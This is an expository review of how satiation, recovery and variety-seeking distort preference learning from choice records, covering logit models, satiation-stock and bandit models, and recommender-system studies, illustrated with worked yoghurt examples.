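# Learning user preferences from choices shaped by satiation and variety-seeking

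## How do satiation and novelty-seeking shape a record of choices?

Preference learning estimates what a person wants from their choices, ratings, statements or other behaviour. It usually relies on a record of choices, which reflects both lasting taste and passing states. Lasting taste is called base liking, meaning how much a person enjoys an item when they are not tired of it. The passing states come largely from satiation, a temporary fall in enjoyment after recently consuming the same thing or similar things, and from recovery, the return of enjoyment towards its usual level over time. Some people are also novelty-seeking, meaning they value change or newness in itself. Variety-seeking is broader and covers any choice of something different from last time, whatever the motive.

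Suppose someone values yoghurt A at 10 and yoghurt B at 8. Eating either one lowers its value by 3 the next day, and its value returns to normal the day after that. On Monday the person picks A. On Tuesday A is worth only 7, so the person picks B. By Wednesday A has recovered to 10 and B has dropped to 5, so the person picks A again, and the choices continue to alternate. A learner that counts choices finds an even split and infers indifference, although this person prefers A by two points. If the choices were a week apart, both yoghurts would recover fully in between, and the same person would pick A every time.

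A planner who applies either record to the other schedule will choose badly. A weekly delivery that alternated A and B, based on the daily record, would give an average value of 9 per pot instead of the 10 that A alone would give. Serving A every morning, based on the weekly record, is worse because it gives 7 a day from the second day on (if the drops do not pile up), compared with an average of 9 for alternation. The daily sequence would also be the same if B were worth 9.9 or 7.1.

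Real recovery varies more than this. *Desire over Time*, a review chapter on satiation (Redden, 2015), cites an experiment in which people ate the same macaroni cheese once a week for five weeks and showed no satiation, which fits the weekly yoghurt well. But it also cites one in which people heard the chorus of their favourite song 20 times and had recovered very little three weeks later. *Is variety the spice of life?* describes satiation as fairly short-lived in general, with preferences typically returning to their level before consumption. That is probably the right default for food, but it is less reliable for music.

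### How a preference learner reads choices

Most preference learning gives each item a number, its utility, and adds a rule that turns utilities into probabilities of choice. The most popular is the logit rule. If uᵢ is the utility of item i, the probability that a person picks i is

P(i) = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

where the sum runs over everything on offer. With only two options the rule reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B))), so that only the difference between the utilities matters. Equal utilities give one half, and a difference of 2 gives about 0.88.

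*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) sets out a derivation of the logit formula. Each option has a utility plus random noise, and the person chooses the option with the highest total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the choice probabilities take exactly the logit form. Gaussian noise gives the Thurstone–Mosteller model instead. To fit the logit rule, a learner searches for the utilities that make the observed choices most probable.

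Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is used to train chatbots, relies on the same method. People compare two responses and a model learns a score for each, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out amounts to estimating a logit choice model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the two-option version assumes that preferences are transitive, that a single number captures them, that only differences in that number matter, and that comparisons are independent of one another. It adds that these assumptions often fail in practice. The guide uses "independent" mainly to mean that it should not matter who does the comparing. The yoghurt eater violates independence in a different way, because Monday's choice changes Tuesday's.

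The basic formula does not include yesterday's choice. If the yoghurt values serve as logit utilities, so that the person now chooses with some noise, they pick A 88% of the time on the weekly schedule, and a learner that assumes fixed utilities correctly recovers the gap of 2. On the daily schedule, the chance of A is 27% on the day after A and 99% on the day after B, so they pick A about 58% of the time in the long run. The same learner would infer a gap of 0.3 from that share, and more days of data would only bring its estimate closer to 0.3.

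Recommender systems nonetheless usually assume fixed utilities. According to *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), most latent factor models, which describe users and items by hidden numbers learned from data, assume that a user's preference for an item does not change with time, though some deep-learning systems do track changes. Other methods let past choices affect later ones, but in the opposite direction from satiation. *A Statistical Framework for Learning Preferences from the Past* (Sadhukhan, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people are more likely to choose options they have chosen more often, an idea adapted from a model of how ants choose among existing paths. After the yoghurt eater chooses A, B, A, this assumption makes A the likelier next choice, even though the eater is about to choose B.

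*Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) comes closer to the structure that satiation calls for. It combines logit choices with a lasting inherent profile for each user and a current profile that drifts towards whatever the user has consumed. This drift, however, pulls people towards repetition rather than away from it. That is plausible, since habits exist and Redden grants that enjoyment can rise as an unknown thing becomes familiar. *Modeling Inertia and Variety Seeking Tendencies in Brand Choice Behavior* allows the same person to show inertia at one time and variety-seeking at another, depending on what they chose before. A learner therefore cannot safely assume in advance whether past choices make repetition more or less likely, or by how much.

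### Which liking?

A learner that accounts for past consumption still has to decide whether to estimate current desire or lasting preference. Choices most directly reflect current desire, which Redden thinks is nearly all there is to measure. He calls it "somewhat inadequate" to label someone a chocoholic, as if the desire were an enduring trait, when satiation keeps changing it. This seems to go too far, because recovery from satiation requires a level for desire to return to, and the macaroni eaters apparently had one. *Variety-seeking in product choice behavior* (van Trijp, 1995) combines a static component for long-term preference with a dynamic one that responds to previous consumption. A person switches when the sum of the two is higher for another item than for the last one chosen.

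*Back to Bentham?* (1997) distinguishes decision utility, the weight an outcome has in a choice, from experienced utility, the pleasure or pain of the outcome itself. People can report experienced utility as it happens or afterwards, but retrospective judgements contain systematic errors, which can lead people to prefer a plainly worse option. People can also mispredict how their enjoyment will change. Redden describes a study whose participants ate an unfamiliar yoghurt every day for a week. They expected to like it less as the days passed, but came to like it more.

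For example, a person might have a base liking of 10 for a pot of yoghurt A and a current desire of 7 for it on Tuesday morning, having predicted on Monday that it would be worth 5. They might then enjoy it at 8 while eating it and remember it at the weekend as a 6. A choice made before eating depends on the prediction, a rating given while eating is closest to experienced enjoyment, and a review written a month later draws on memory. A learner that pools all three is averaging measurements of different quantities.

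### Why people switch

McAlister and Pessemier's review, *Variety Seeking Behavior* (1982), gave the field its first taxonomy of the many phenomena studied under that name. They found one research tradition that treated varied behaviour as inexplicable and another that tried to explain it, and argued that the two were converging. *Variety-Seeking Behavior in Consumption* (Zhang, 2022) reports that their main division is between derived and direct variety-seeking. Van Trijp describes a similar distinction, in which derived variation serves some further end, such as a lower price, while direct variation is attractive for the switching itself. Van Trijp reserves the term variety-seeking for direct switching, including switching to relieve satiation, which is a narrower use than in most of the literature.

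Satiation has the best laboratory evidence. Food researchers study it as sensory-specific satiety, the decline in a food's pleasantness as a person eats it, relative to foods they have not eaten. In the standard test, people taste and rate several foods, eat one of them, and then rate them all again. Wilkinson and Brunstrom (2016), in *Sensory specific satiety*, ran this test with cheese and crackers, crisps, cookies and cake. Among the 40 women who rated all four foods, pleasantness on a 100-millimetre scale fell by 24.7 mm for the food they had eaten and by 3.8 mm on average for the others. Desire to eat fell by 32.3 mm and 6.6 mm respectively. General fullness can't explain these gaps, because it should lower the ratings of all four foods.

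In *Savoring Satiety*, a small brain-imaging study, Simon, Müller and colleagues (2025) gave 23 people repeated small doses of glucose solution and let them choose 13 times between more glucose and plain water. They chose water every time. Over the session, their liking for glucose fell and their liking for water rose. The researchers designed the task to push people towards water by requiring a dose of glucose between choices, so the result doesn't measure how strong satiation is in daily life. But a learner with only those choices as data would infer that these people never want anything sweet.

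A person who is satiated on their favourite item should choose the runner-up next and return to the favourite once their liking for it recovers, so they should switch less when more time passes between servings. People can also become satiated on an attribute. Redden reports that the drop in liking spreads to other foods that share the eaten food's flavour, texture, shape or smell. In that case, a person who had strawberry yoghurt yesterday also avoids strawberry ice cream today, but may happily eat another flavour from the same maker. Purchase data fit this pattern. Zhang describes a 2001 study by Inman, using three years of records from almost 2,000 consumers, in which people switched flavours of tortilla chips and cake mixes more than they switched brands.

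Attribute satiation is a particular problem for the logit rule, which keeps the ratio between two options' probabilities the same whatever else is on the menu. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) warns that the rule cannot correctly predict choices from a changed menu when utilities are correlated. Shared flavours produce this correlation, because the utilities of all options containing strawberry rise and fall together.

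Attention also affects satiation, which makes a tally of consumed attributes harder to interpret. In an experiment by Redden, people who ate jellybeans labelled by specific flavour tired of them more slowly than people who ate the same assortment labelled simply as jellybeans. It is less clear how far satiation depends on remembering what one ate. Redden cites evidence that amnesia reduces it, while Wilkinson and Brunstrom cite a study that found sensory-specific satiety in amnesic patients over several meals. Perhaps satiation has a bodily or perceptual component that works without memory, as well as a judgement ("I've had this a lot lately") that needs it. If so, a learner with a perfect log of consumption would still lack some information about how the person sees their past consumption.

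If the person instead likes change for its own sake, they will switch away from A even after a week, when no satiation is left, and may prefer a yoghurt they have never had to the familiar B. Clean evidence for this is hard to get. In *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task*, Seiler, Dan and colleagues (2022) offered people two unrewarded options. In the visual version, one option always showed the same picture, while the other showed pictures drawn from a set of 449. Within a few tens of trials, participants avoided the monotonous option in about 80% of their choices.

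The participants seem to have been escaping monotony more than pursuing novelty, although their choices look like novelty-seeking. They described the task as unpleasant and unexciting, much as they described imagined boredom and unlike imagined curiosity. Those who reported more boredom also avoided monotony more (a correlation of 0.32 in the confirming experiment). Whether to call such avoidance novelty-seeking or satiation on a stimulus is partly a question of wording. Participants gave up nothing by choosing variety in this experiment, so the results cannot show how much good yoghurt a person would give up for a change.

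People also seek variety for reasons that have little to do with satiation. *Consumer Variety-Seeking Among Goods and Services* (Kahn, 1995) reviews the reasons for variety-seeking, which Zhang lists as satiation or the need for stimulation, changes in the external situation, and uncertainty about future preferences. Someone unsure what they will want on Thursday can hedge by buying one of each. People who hedge should pick a mixed bundle when they choose several items at once for later occasions (advance choice), but hedging gives them no reason to switch when they pick one item just before eating it (choice at the moment), because they already know what they feel like. Hedging is therefore one possible source of the gap that experimenters find between the two ways of choosing.

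If people try new options to gather information, they should sample many at first and fewer over time. A person who has never tried yoghurt C buys it to find out whether they like it, then either keeps buying it or returns to A for good. Van Trijp calls this motive curiosity and notes that it raises the value of what the person did not choose last time, whereas boredom and satiation lower the value of what they did choose.

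A person may also choose experiences for the memories they will have later. Keinan and Kivetz (2010) propose that some consumers collect new experiences to build an "experiential CV". They attribute this to a wish to use time productively, so it supports the memory motive only indirectly. Such a person should prefer whatever they haven't yet done and, unlike someone who is merely satiated, should not return to an old favourite once satiation fades, because a repeat adds nothing to the collection.

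*The Impact of Private versus Public Consumption on Variety-Seeking Behavior* (Ratner and Kahn, 2002) reports three experiments in which people chose more variety when others would see their choices, partly because they expected others to think better of them for it. The effect disappeared when a social cue signalled that sticking to one's favourites was fine. Ariely's *Sequential Variety-Seeking in Group Settings* tracked real orders of food and drink and found that people at the same table chose more varied dishes than random sampling from all the tables would produce. In the beer study, the effect disappeared when group members had to choose individually. This implies that who is present affects the next yoghurt choice more than when it is made. The same person might eat A every day at home but pick B at the office after a colleague takes A.

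A record may show B chosen after A because of any of these motives, or because the shop had run out of A. These causes lead to different later choices. The person may return to A after a break from it, return to A when choosing in private, or not return to A at all.

### Baskets of noodles and mugs

In *Neural Mechanisms of Choice Diversification*, Couwenberg, Boksem and colleagues (2020) tried to separate satiation from novelty-seeking within a single task. They scanned the brains of 45 people and analysed data from 41, excluding four who had moved too much. At least three days before the scan, participants rated 200 products on a scale from 0 to 10. The products came in 40 categories of five, mostly foods such as instant noodles and soup, but also items such as socks and mugs. Products within a category had the same brand and a similar price but differed in flavour, scent or colour.

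In the scanner, participants saw one product at a time and accepted or rejected it. Accepted products went into a basket that stayed on the screen. The basket closed at three items in the 35 categories used in the analysis, but other rounds closed at one, two or four, so participants did not know whether an acceptance would be their last. They could reject as many products as they liked while waiting for something better, and at the end they took home the contents of one basket. The program tended to show lower-ranked products first, to draw rejections, and later showed both accepted and rejected products again.

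Most of the 1,435 baskets were mixed, with 47.2% holding two different items and 33.2% holding three different items. Only 19.6% held three of the same item. Because of this mixing, the items participants accepted scored on average 0.74 points lower in liking than their favourite in the category.

Participants accepted the two best-liked products in a category with probability 0.863 when the product offered was not yet in the basket and 0.552 when it was. The researchers call this satiation. They measured novelty-seeking with the third- and fourth-ranked products, which participants accepted with probability 0.331 when the basket was empty and 0.453 when it held other items but not the one on offer. Under a logit rule with rejection as the alternative, having the item in the basket lowers its utility by about 1.6, and having only other items there raises it by about 0.5. These figures are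 rough because they pool different people and products, but they suggest that the satiation effect is much larger.

The brain data offer weak support for both effects. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region that responds to expected reward, fell when a previously accepted product reappeared (p = 0.028). Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which helps to compute and compare values, rose when a rejected product reappeared after others had entered the basket (p = 0.027), even when the person rejected it again. The team tested three regions for each effect, and neither result would remain significant after a simple correction for multiple tests. The team also could not show that activity fell more in the striatum than in the prefrontal region, so at best only novelty-seeking can be tied to a single brain area.

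The novelty-seeking result could also arise without any preference for novelty. A shopper with an empty basket has reason to reject the third-best noodles, because the favourite may turn up next. Once the favourite is in the basket and a second packet of it appeals less, the shopper has less to wait for, and the third-best becomes worth taking. The rise from 0.331 to 0.453 could then be a by-product of satiation. The prefrontal result doesn't rule this out, since Couwenberg and colleagues cite work that links the region to the value of the alternatives a person passes up.

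The label "satiation" also needs care, because participants did not consume the products between choices. Couwenberg and colleagues acknowledge that satiation in the strict sense requires consumption, and suggest that their participants were responding to anticipated satiation. That is plausible for soup, but a simpler explanation for mugs is that a second identical one is of little use. Hedging would also produce the same refusals for any product that people would take home and use later. The line between anticipated and actual satiation may not be perfectly sharp, since Redden reports that imagining eating a food can make people tire of it. But anticipated satiation is a forecast, and it can be wrong. For example, someone may turn down a second packet of their favourite noodles because they expect to be sick of them, and then not open the first for a fortnight.

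## How can a learner model satiation and recovery?

A learner can account for satiation by keeping track of what a person has recently consumed and letting that history lower the value of having the same thing again. Instead of a fixed utility, item k then has a value at time t of

vₖ(t) = bₖ − λₖ sₖ(t)

Here bₖ is the person's base liking for the item and sₖ(t) is a satiation stock, which jumps each time they consume the item and decays over time. The factor λₖ sets how much each unit of stock reduces enjoyment. The stock is part of the state, which is everything about the past that affects what happens next.

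The logit rule stays the same except that v replaces u. Given an assumed decay rate, the learner can compute the stock on every date from the record of past consumption. It can therefore fit the base likings, sensitivities and decay rates together, though real records may not contain enough information to determine them all.

### Tiring of an attribute

McAlister (1981), in *A Dynamic Attribute Satiation Model of Variety Seeking Behavior*, built an early model of this kind for soft drinks. It keeps a stock, which McAlister calls an inventory, for each attribute rather than for each drink. A cola adds to the inventories of sweetness, caffeine and so on, and a fixed fraction of each inventory survives to the next day. The preference for drink k is

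−Σⱼ wⱼ (Iⱼ + xₖⱼ − x*ⱼ)²

where Iⱼ is the current inventory of attribute j, xₖⱼ is the amount of it in the drink, x*ⱼ is the person's ideal level and wⱼ is how much the attribute matters to them. The best drink is the one that brings the inventories closest to their ideals, so a person can be short of an attribute as well as tired of it.

In McAlister's illustration, a Coke has 9 units of caffeine, a Dr Pepper has 7, and a person's inventory of caffeine halves every day. Suppose someone cares only about caffeine and has an ideal level of 12. On the first day, a Coke would leave them 3 units short and a Dr Pepper 5 short, so they choose the Coke. By the next day, the 9 units have fallen to 4.5. A second Coke would bring them to 13.5, which is 1.5 too many, while a Dr Pepper would bring them to 11.5, which is only 0.5 too few, so they switch to Dr Pepper.

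A learner that asked for this person's preferences on the second day and ignored the inventory would estimate their ideal at 7.5 units instead of 12. McAlister proves that ignoring inventory always makes the estimated ideal too low by exactly the current inventory, but leaves the importance weights correct. Asking people what they like "in general" still gives an ideal that is too low, by an average inventory instead of today's.

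Jeuland's earlier model (1978) gave each brand its own stock, so a person could drink Pepsi all week and still want a Coke as much as ever. McAlister's model predicts that they would want it less, which fits the evidence that satiation spreads to foods with a similar flavour or texture.

To test the model, 36 business students kept soft-drink diaries for 81 days in 1978 and ranked ten brands twice a week. McAlister fitted each student's ideals and weights to the first 50 days and then predicted the drinks they chose in the last 30. The model did better than two versions without inventories, even though McAlister had set the surviving fraction to one half for every student and attribute. Estimating the models just once took over an hour of computer time. The result is decent evidence that past consumption matters, but the comparison was a little uneven because the versions without inventories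 each used a single ranking per student, either the first or an average, while the full model used all of them. The diaries also left out cake and other sources of sweetness that add to the inventory. *Patterns of brand choice when consumers follow a dynamic satiation process* later proposed a way to estimate the model from purchase data.

### Rebounding bandits

Machine-learning researchers usually treat satiation as a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A learner faces several machines, or arms, with unknown payouts and pulls one in each round. It sees only that arm's payout, so it must divide its pulls between finding out which arms are good and using the best one so far. For a recommender, an arm is an item, a pull is a recommendation and the payout, or reward, is the user's enjoyment. In the ordinary version, each arm's average reward stays fixed, so a learner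 that knew the averages would always pull the arm with the highest one.

Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2021), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, let rewards fall with use and recover with rest. The satiation stock of arm k follows

sₖ(t) = γₖ [sₖ(t−1) + uₖ(t−1)] + zₖ(t−1)

and pulling the arm gives a reward of

μₖ(t) = bₖ − λₖ sₖ(t)

Here uₖ(t−1) is 1 if the learner pulled arm k in the previous round and 0 otherwise. The retention factor γₖ (0 ≤ γₖ < 1) is the share of the stock that carries over to the next round, so a high γₖ means slow recovery. The term zₖ is random noise with mean zero that covers everything else affecting satiation. Base reward bₖ and sensitivity λₖ work as before, and the stock stays at zero until the first pull.

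Take the two yoghurts again, with base likings of 10 and 8, and give both γ = 0.5 and λ = 6. One serving then lowers the next day's value by 3, as in the earlier example, but the loss now halves each day instead of vanishing after one. Without noise, a person who always takes whichever yoghurt is worth more that day will alternate:

| Day | Stock of A | Value of A | Stock of B | Value of B | Choice |
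|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 8 | A |
| 2 | 0.5 | 7 | 0 | 8 | B |
| 3 | 0.25 | 8.5 | 0.5 | 5 | A |
| 4 | 0.625 | 6.25 | 0.25 | 6.5 | B |
| 5 | 0.313 | 8.13 | 0.625 | 4.25 | A |

The five days total 41.1, and no other sequence does better. Eating A every day would total only 31.6, because its value would fall from 10 to 7, 5.5, 4.75 and 4.4. On the fourth day the options are nearly equal in value, because the person eats A again on the third day before it has fully recovered from the first.

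Each pair of servings of the same item lowers the total reward by λγᵍ, where g is the number of rounds between them. Two servings of A on consecutive days lower it by 3, and two servings a day further apart lower it by 1.5. If every arm has the same b, γ and λ, the only way to raise the total is to keep repeats far apart. Leqi and colleagues prove that the best spacing with K arms is to go through them in order, over and over. They also prove that the greedy policy, which always pulls the arm with the highest current reward, produces the same cycle. In this case, a person who always picks whatever appeals most at the moment gets the best possible sequence without knowing γ or λ.

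The result depends on equal base rewards as well as equal dynamics. If yoghurt B were worth only 2, a greedy eater would never switch from A, because A's value levels off at 4.

Greedy choice can also be suboptimal when the items differ. Suppose two items have base rewards of 10.75 and 10, with γ = 0.5 and λ = 1, and three days remain. The greedy policy takes the better item twice, for 10.75 and 10.25, and then gets 10 from either item on the last day, a total of 31. A policy that plans ahead takes the lesser item on the second day so that the better one can recover. It gets 10.75, 10 and 10.5, a total of 31.25, which is only slightly more.

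Planning many rounds ahead takes a lot of computation because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of rounds. In a simulation with five arms and 30 rounds, Leqi and colleagues needed 1,610 seconds to compute the best plan for all 30 rounds. Planning in blocks of up to 15 rounds took less than two seconds and produced a similar total reward.

### Learning the dynamics from one person

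All of this assumes that the planner knows b, γ and λ. To estimate them, Leqi and colleagues pull one arm many times in a row. The first pull reveals the base reward, because the stock is still zero. Subtracting each later reward from the first gives the amount that satiation has taken off, which they call x. Over consecutive pulls,

xⱼ₊₁ = γxⱼ + λγ + noise

Each drop is a linear function of the one before it, so an ordinary least-squares regression recovers both parameters. The slope is γ, and dividing the intercept by the slope gives λ. For yoghurt A the drops are 0, 3, 4.5, 5.25 and 5.625. Each is half the previous one plus 3, so γ is 0.5 and λ is 3 / 0.5 = 6. With noise, the estimation error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of pulls. The proof takes some care because a person's satiation cannot be reset to start the experiment again, so the data come from a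 single trajectory in which every observation depends on the last.

The algorithm Explore-Estimate-Plan (EEP) combines these steps. Out of T rounds, it uses about T^(2/3) for exploration, pulling each arm in one unbroken run. It then fits the regressions and plans the remaining rounds in blocks of w, treating the estimates as true. For a year of dinners chosen from five dishes, exploration would last about 51 days, with each dish served about ten nights in a row, which few people would accept. Leqi and colleagues also consider cycling through the arms, which would be easier to tolerate, but unbroken runs keep the regression simple.

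EEP's regret is the reward it loses compared with someone who knows the true parameters and fixes the best sequence of w pulls at the start of each block. If T is large enough and w is at most T^(2/3), the total regret grows no faster than √K · T^(2/3) · log T. Ignoring the logarithm, the bound on the average regret per round halves when the horizon becomes eight times longer.

EEP's guarantee is limited because its regret bound does not count the harm that one block does to the next. The benchmark starts each block with whatever satiation the learner has already caused, so if EEP has left someone sick of their favourite dish, the benchmark has the same problem. Leqi and colleagues warn that low regret over one-round blocks need not mean a high total reward in the long run.

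The experiments used simulated rewards from five arms over horizons of 60 to 400 rounds. Regret grew at close to the predicted rate, which confirms that the mathematics works when the satiation equation is exactly right, but the experiments didn't test whether people's satiation follows that equation.

Two further assumptions limit the method's use for learning preferences. The first is that the learner observes enjoyment as a number, whereas a record of choices shows only which option was chosen. The second is that each arm has its own stock, as in Jeuland's model. Leqi and colleagues point out that a diner who is sick of one pizzeria would probably avoid another one too, but they leave such interactions between arms to future work. Attribute inventories like McAlister's would be an obvious way to add them.

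### Counting the time since last use

A simpler approach drops the stock and makes an item's value depend only on how long ago the person last had it. *Recharging Bandits* (Kleinberg and Immorlica, 2018) assumes that the expected reward is an increasing, concave function of this time, so recovery is fastest at first and then slows. *Recovering Bandits* (Pike-Burke and Grunewalder, 2019) treats the function's shape as unknown and estimates it with Gaussian processes, a flexible method for fitting curves.

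The original yoghurt eater, who recovers fully after a day's break, fits this description well. But these models cannot represent someone who enjoys a dish less on each successive night, because the time since last use is the same after two servings in a row as after ten. Planning remains hard despite the simplification. Papadigenopoulos, Caramanis and Shakkottai (2022), in *Non-Stationary Bandits under Recharging Payoffs*, note that finding the best sequence is NP-hard even when the planner knows every reward function, so no known method solves all large cases efficiently.

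Laforgue, Clerici and colleagues (2021), in *A Last Switch Dependent Analysis of Satiation and Seasonality in Bandits*, also track how many rounds in a row the learner has pulled an arm. Each arm's state is a single whole number, which is −3 if the learner has pulled the arm in each of the last three rounds and 3 if it has left the arm alone for three rounds. The reward can fall as a run of pulls gets longer, so the model captures growing boredom. During a break, the reward can follow any bounded pattern, including one that rises and falls. A song could therefore appeal most every seventh round, which the authors call seasonality.

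The last-switch model keeps no record of a run once the run ends. With the parameters in the table, the rebounding model values yoghurt A at 8.5 if a person eats it once and then skips a day, but at only 7.1 if they eat it five days in a row and then skip a day. The last-switch model assigns the same value in both cases, because its count resets to 1 after a single day off. That may be a tolerable simplification for food, but it seems wrong for a song that someone has played so often that they are sick of it.

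Greedy choice is also riskier when a model allows more shapes of recovery. Laforgue and colleagues report that under the concave functions of recharging bandits, a greedy policy that knows the rewards earns at least half of the best possible total. Their own model has no such guarantee. In their example, one arm gives a reward of 1 after any break and almost nothing when pulled twice in a row, while the other arm always gives nothing. The greedy policy keeps pulling the first arm for its tiny reward, although alternating between the arms would earn 1 every second round.

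Their learning algorithm plans in blocks and ignores the first reward from each arm in a block, because that reward depends on what happened before the block began. Its regret against the best possible policy grows roughly as KT^(3/4), where K is the number of arms, but it must solve another NP-hard problem to achieve this. In a small simulation, one arm gave a high reward only when exactly three rounds had passed since its last use. The algorithm learned to use the arm at that interval, while a greedy policy that knew all the rewards lost the timing after it switched to a better arm.

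Seasonality of this kind is measured in rounds rather than hours. *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (Shen, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the week into 35 time slots and estimates a separate set of preferences for each, since a user may want coffee shops on weekday mornings and bars at night. These preferences depend on the slot and not directly on what the user has just consumed, so they are the same whether the user has already had two coffees this morning or none.

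### When repetition raises liking

Some models of changing preferences run in the opposite direction. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, turn three findings from psychology into equations for recommender systems. Mere exposure is the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. If π(t) is a list of numbers that describes a user's tastes and v(t) describes the item the system shows, the equation is

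π(t+1) = π(t) + α[v(t) − π(t)]

so that each exposure moves the user's tastes a fraction α of the way towards the item. Keep showing the same item and the tastes converge on it. This can represent a growing habit or an acquired taste, but it cannot represent a person getting tired of anything.

Their equation for hedonic adaptation, the return of happiness to a baseline, moves tastes back towards a fixed point whatever the system recommends. It has no term for the direct effect of consumption, so it describes recovery without the satiation that comes before it. This is odd because they cite evidence of such an effect, including a study in which enjoyment of a song dropped by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into the song.

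Boredom does appear in their third model, operant conditioning, where tastes move towards items that turn out better than expected and away from items that disappoint. In simulations with a greedy recommender, the user likes an item more and more until expectations catch up. A small disappointment then starts a decline in which the user loses all interest, until something else happens to surprise them. The authors found no evidence of such swings in the psychological literature and suggest the formula may need changing.

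Curmei and colleagues also show that variety is a poor measure of whether a system has learned someone's preferences. They simulated users who follow the mere-exposure rule and built a recommender that shows only items in the direction in which a user's tastes have already moved. The recommender changed these users' tastes, and as a result it beat a standard recommender on both average rating and diversity of consumption. A system that works well for people with stable tastes and ordinary satiation might score lower on both.

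*Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2024) uses a model closer to choice data. In each round, a system offers k items and the person picks one, with probabilities that depend on a memory of past selections that gives older ones less weight. In its general form, the model can represent satiation because an item's score can fall as its share of memory grows. But the paper's strongest results require scores that stay within fixed multiples of a rising straight line, so familiarity generally makes an item more attractive. The memory also records each item's share of past selections rather than the amount consumed. Time spent choosing nothing leaves those shares unchanged, so a person recovers from one item only by choosing others.

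Listening data suggest that a learner may need to model both liking that grows with exposure and interest that falls with satiation. *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (2025) analyses logs of repeated music listening and finds that, on average, interest in a song rises over the first plays, peaks at around the tenth and then declines, though some listeners stay engaged while others drop the song. A model could represent this curve by combining base liking that grows over the first few plays with a satiation stock that builds up and decays. A learner that modelled only satiation would mistake the early rise for recovery or noise, while one that modelled only mere exposure would keep playing the song after interest had peaked.

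### Recommenders that limit repetition or novelty

Many systems handle repetition by adding a fixed bonus for variety, which, unlike satiation, doesn't fade with time. Suppose a planner adds 3 points to any yoghurt that differs from the last one. After a serving of A, which scores 10, yoghurt B scores 8 + 3 = 11, so the planner alternates. On a daily schedule, the satiation model makes the same choices. On a weekly schedule, the planner still alternates, for an average enjoyment of about 9. The satiation model picks A every time, for an average of about 9.95, because last week's serving lowers A's enjoyment by only 0.05 points. The bonus also stays the same whether the person has had one serving or ten. It would suit someone who values change for its own sake, but for everyone else it is right only at the interval it was tuned for.

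*LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (Xia, Peng and Wang, 2026) uses a language model instead of such a bonus. Its system, LERL, gives the language model Llama-3-8B a user's history of categories and clicks, along with written lessons from earlier sessions. It then prompts the model to choose which categories to recommend next, with the aim of leaving out those the user has seen too much of. A second component, which learns by trial and error, picks six items from the chosen categories.

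LERL earned more total reward per session than eight other reinforcement-learning methods on two video datasets, KuaiRand (27,077 users) and KuaiRec (7,176 users). Measured in clicks, its total reward was 12.3 on KuaiRand against 9.8 for the best competitor, a gain of 25%, and 10.5 against 9.2 on KuaiRec, a gain of 14%. These gains came from longer sessions. LERL's reward per round was level with the best competitor's on KuaiRand and lower than that of four of the eight methods on KuaiRec.

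The users in these tests were simulated. To model boredom, the simulator brought a user one round closer to quitting whenever consecutive lists shared a category. LERL is designed to avoid repeated categories, so it was bound to benefit. The rule is a fixed penalty on repetition that ignores recovery over time and treats a category the user loves the same as one they barely tolerate. The experiment shows that a language model can help a recommender avoid repetition, but it provides no independent evidence about how quickly people tire of videos.

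*Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) reports that simulated users watch for longer when the videos come from similar categories, and that diversifying the list tends to reduce this prolonged engagement. In LERL's simulator, however, variety keeps users watching. The two simulators cannot both be right about the same users, and neither result shows how much users enjoyed the videos.

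Tests on real users are rarer. *Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a change to YouTube's production system that adjusts predicted satisfaction according to how familiar a video's creator or genre is to the user. It measures familiarity with features such as how often and how recently the user has watched that creator or genre. In A/B tests, which compare users with and without the change, people who got it saw more unfamiliar creators and, at most levels of familiarity, spent less time on familiar content. Total watch time stayed level or rose slightly, which suggests that the earlier system recommended more familiar content than was needed to maintain watch time. But the change corrects a bias in the system's predictions rather than modeling a state of the user, and steady watch time does not show whether people enjoyed the new mix more, less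 or about the same.

A recommender can also offer too much novelty. Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026), in *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, try to find the point at which more novelty stops helping. They ran four standard recommenders on about a million film ratings from 6,040 MovieLens users and 19 million listening events from 1,000 Last.fm users. For each recommendation, they measured how diverse the list was and whether it contained the item the user later chose. On Last.fm, as diversity increased, accuracy fell steadily for one recommender but rose and then levelled off for another. On MovieLens, the curves were mostly flat. Users with short histories reached the levelling-off point earlier.

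The advice to adjust novelty to the individual seems sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. The users never saw these lists, so the study measures how well diverse lists predict past behaviour rather than how people respond to them. The finding about short histories may also be partly an artefact. A user counts as saturated at the first step where more diversity brings no improvement, and when a user has few data points, chance alone will often produce such a step early.

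*Learning to Forget* (2026) is closer to a satiation model. It proposes a mechanism for online shops that estimates each customer's satiation cycle from their long-term purchase history and lowers the scores of items in categories they have recently bought from. Because the system learns each customer's cycle from data, it can suppress one category for longer than another, which a fixed bonus cannot do. However, a purchase cycle is not quite a satiation cycle, since someone who buys a bag of coffee every three weeks is still drinking coffee between purchases and has not tired of it.

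## What data separate lasting taste from satiation and novelty-seeking?

A satiation model will fit almost any record that alternates between two items, so a good fit does not show that satiation caused the alternation. Suppose Maya and Tom each choose one of two yoghurts every morning. Maya, the yoghurt eater from the earlier example, has base likings of 10 for A and 8 for B, and her liking for each drops by 3 points the day after she eats it. Tom's liking for both stays at 8, but he gains 1 point whenever he switches. If Tom starts with A, he and Maya both choose A, B, A, B, and their logs stay identical for as long as they eat yoghurt every day.

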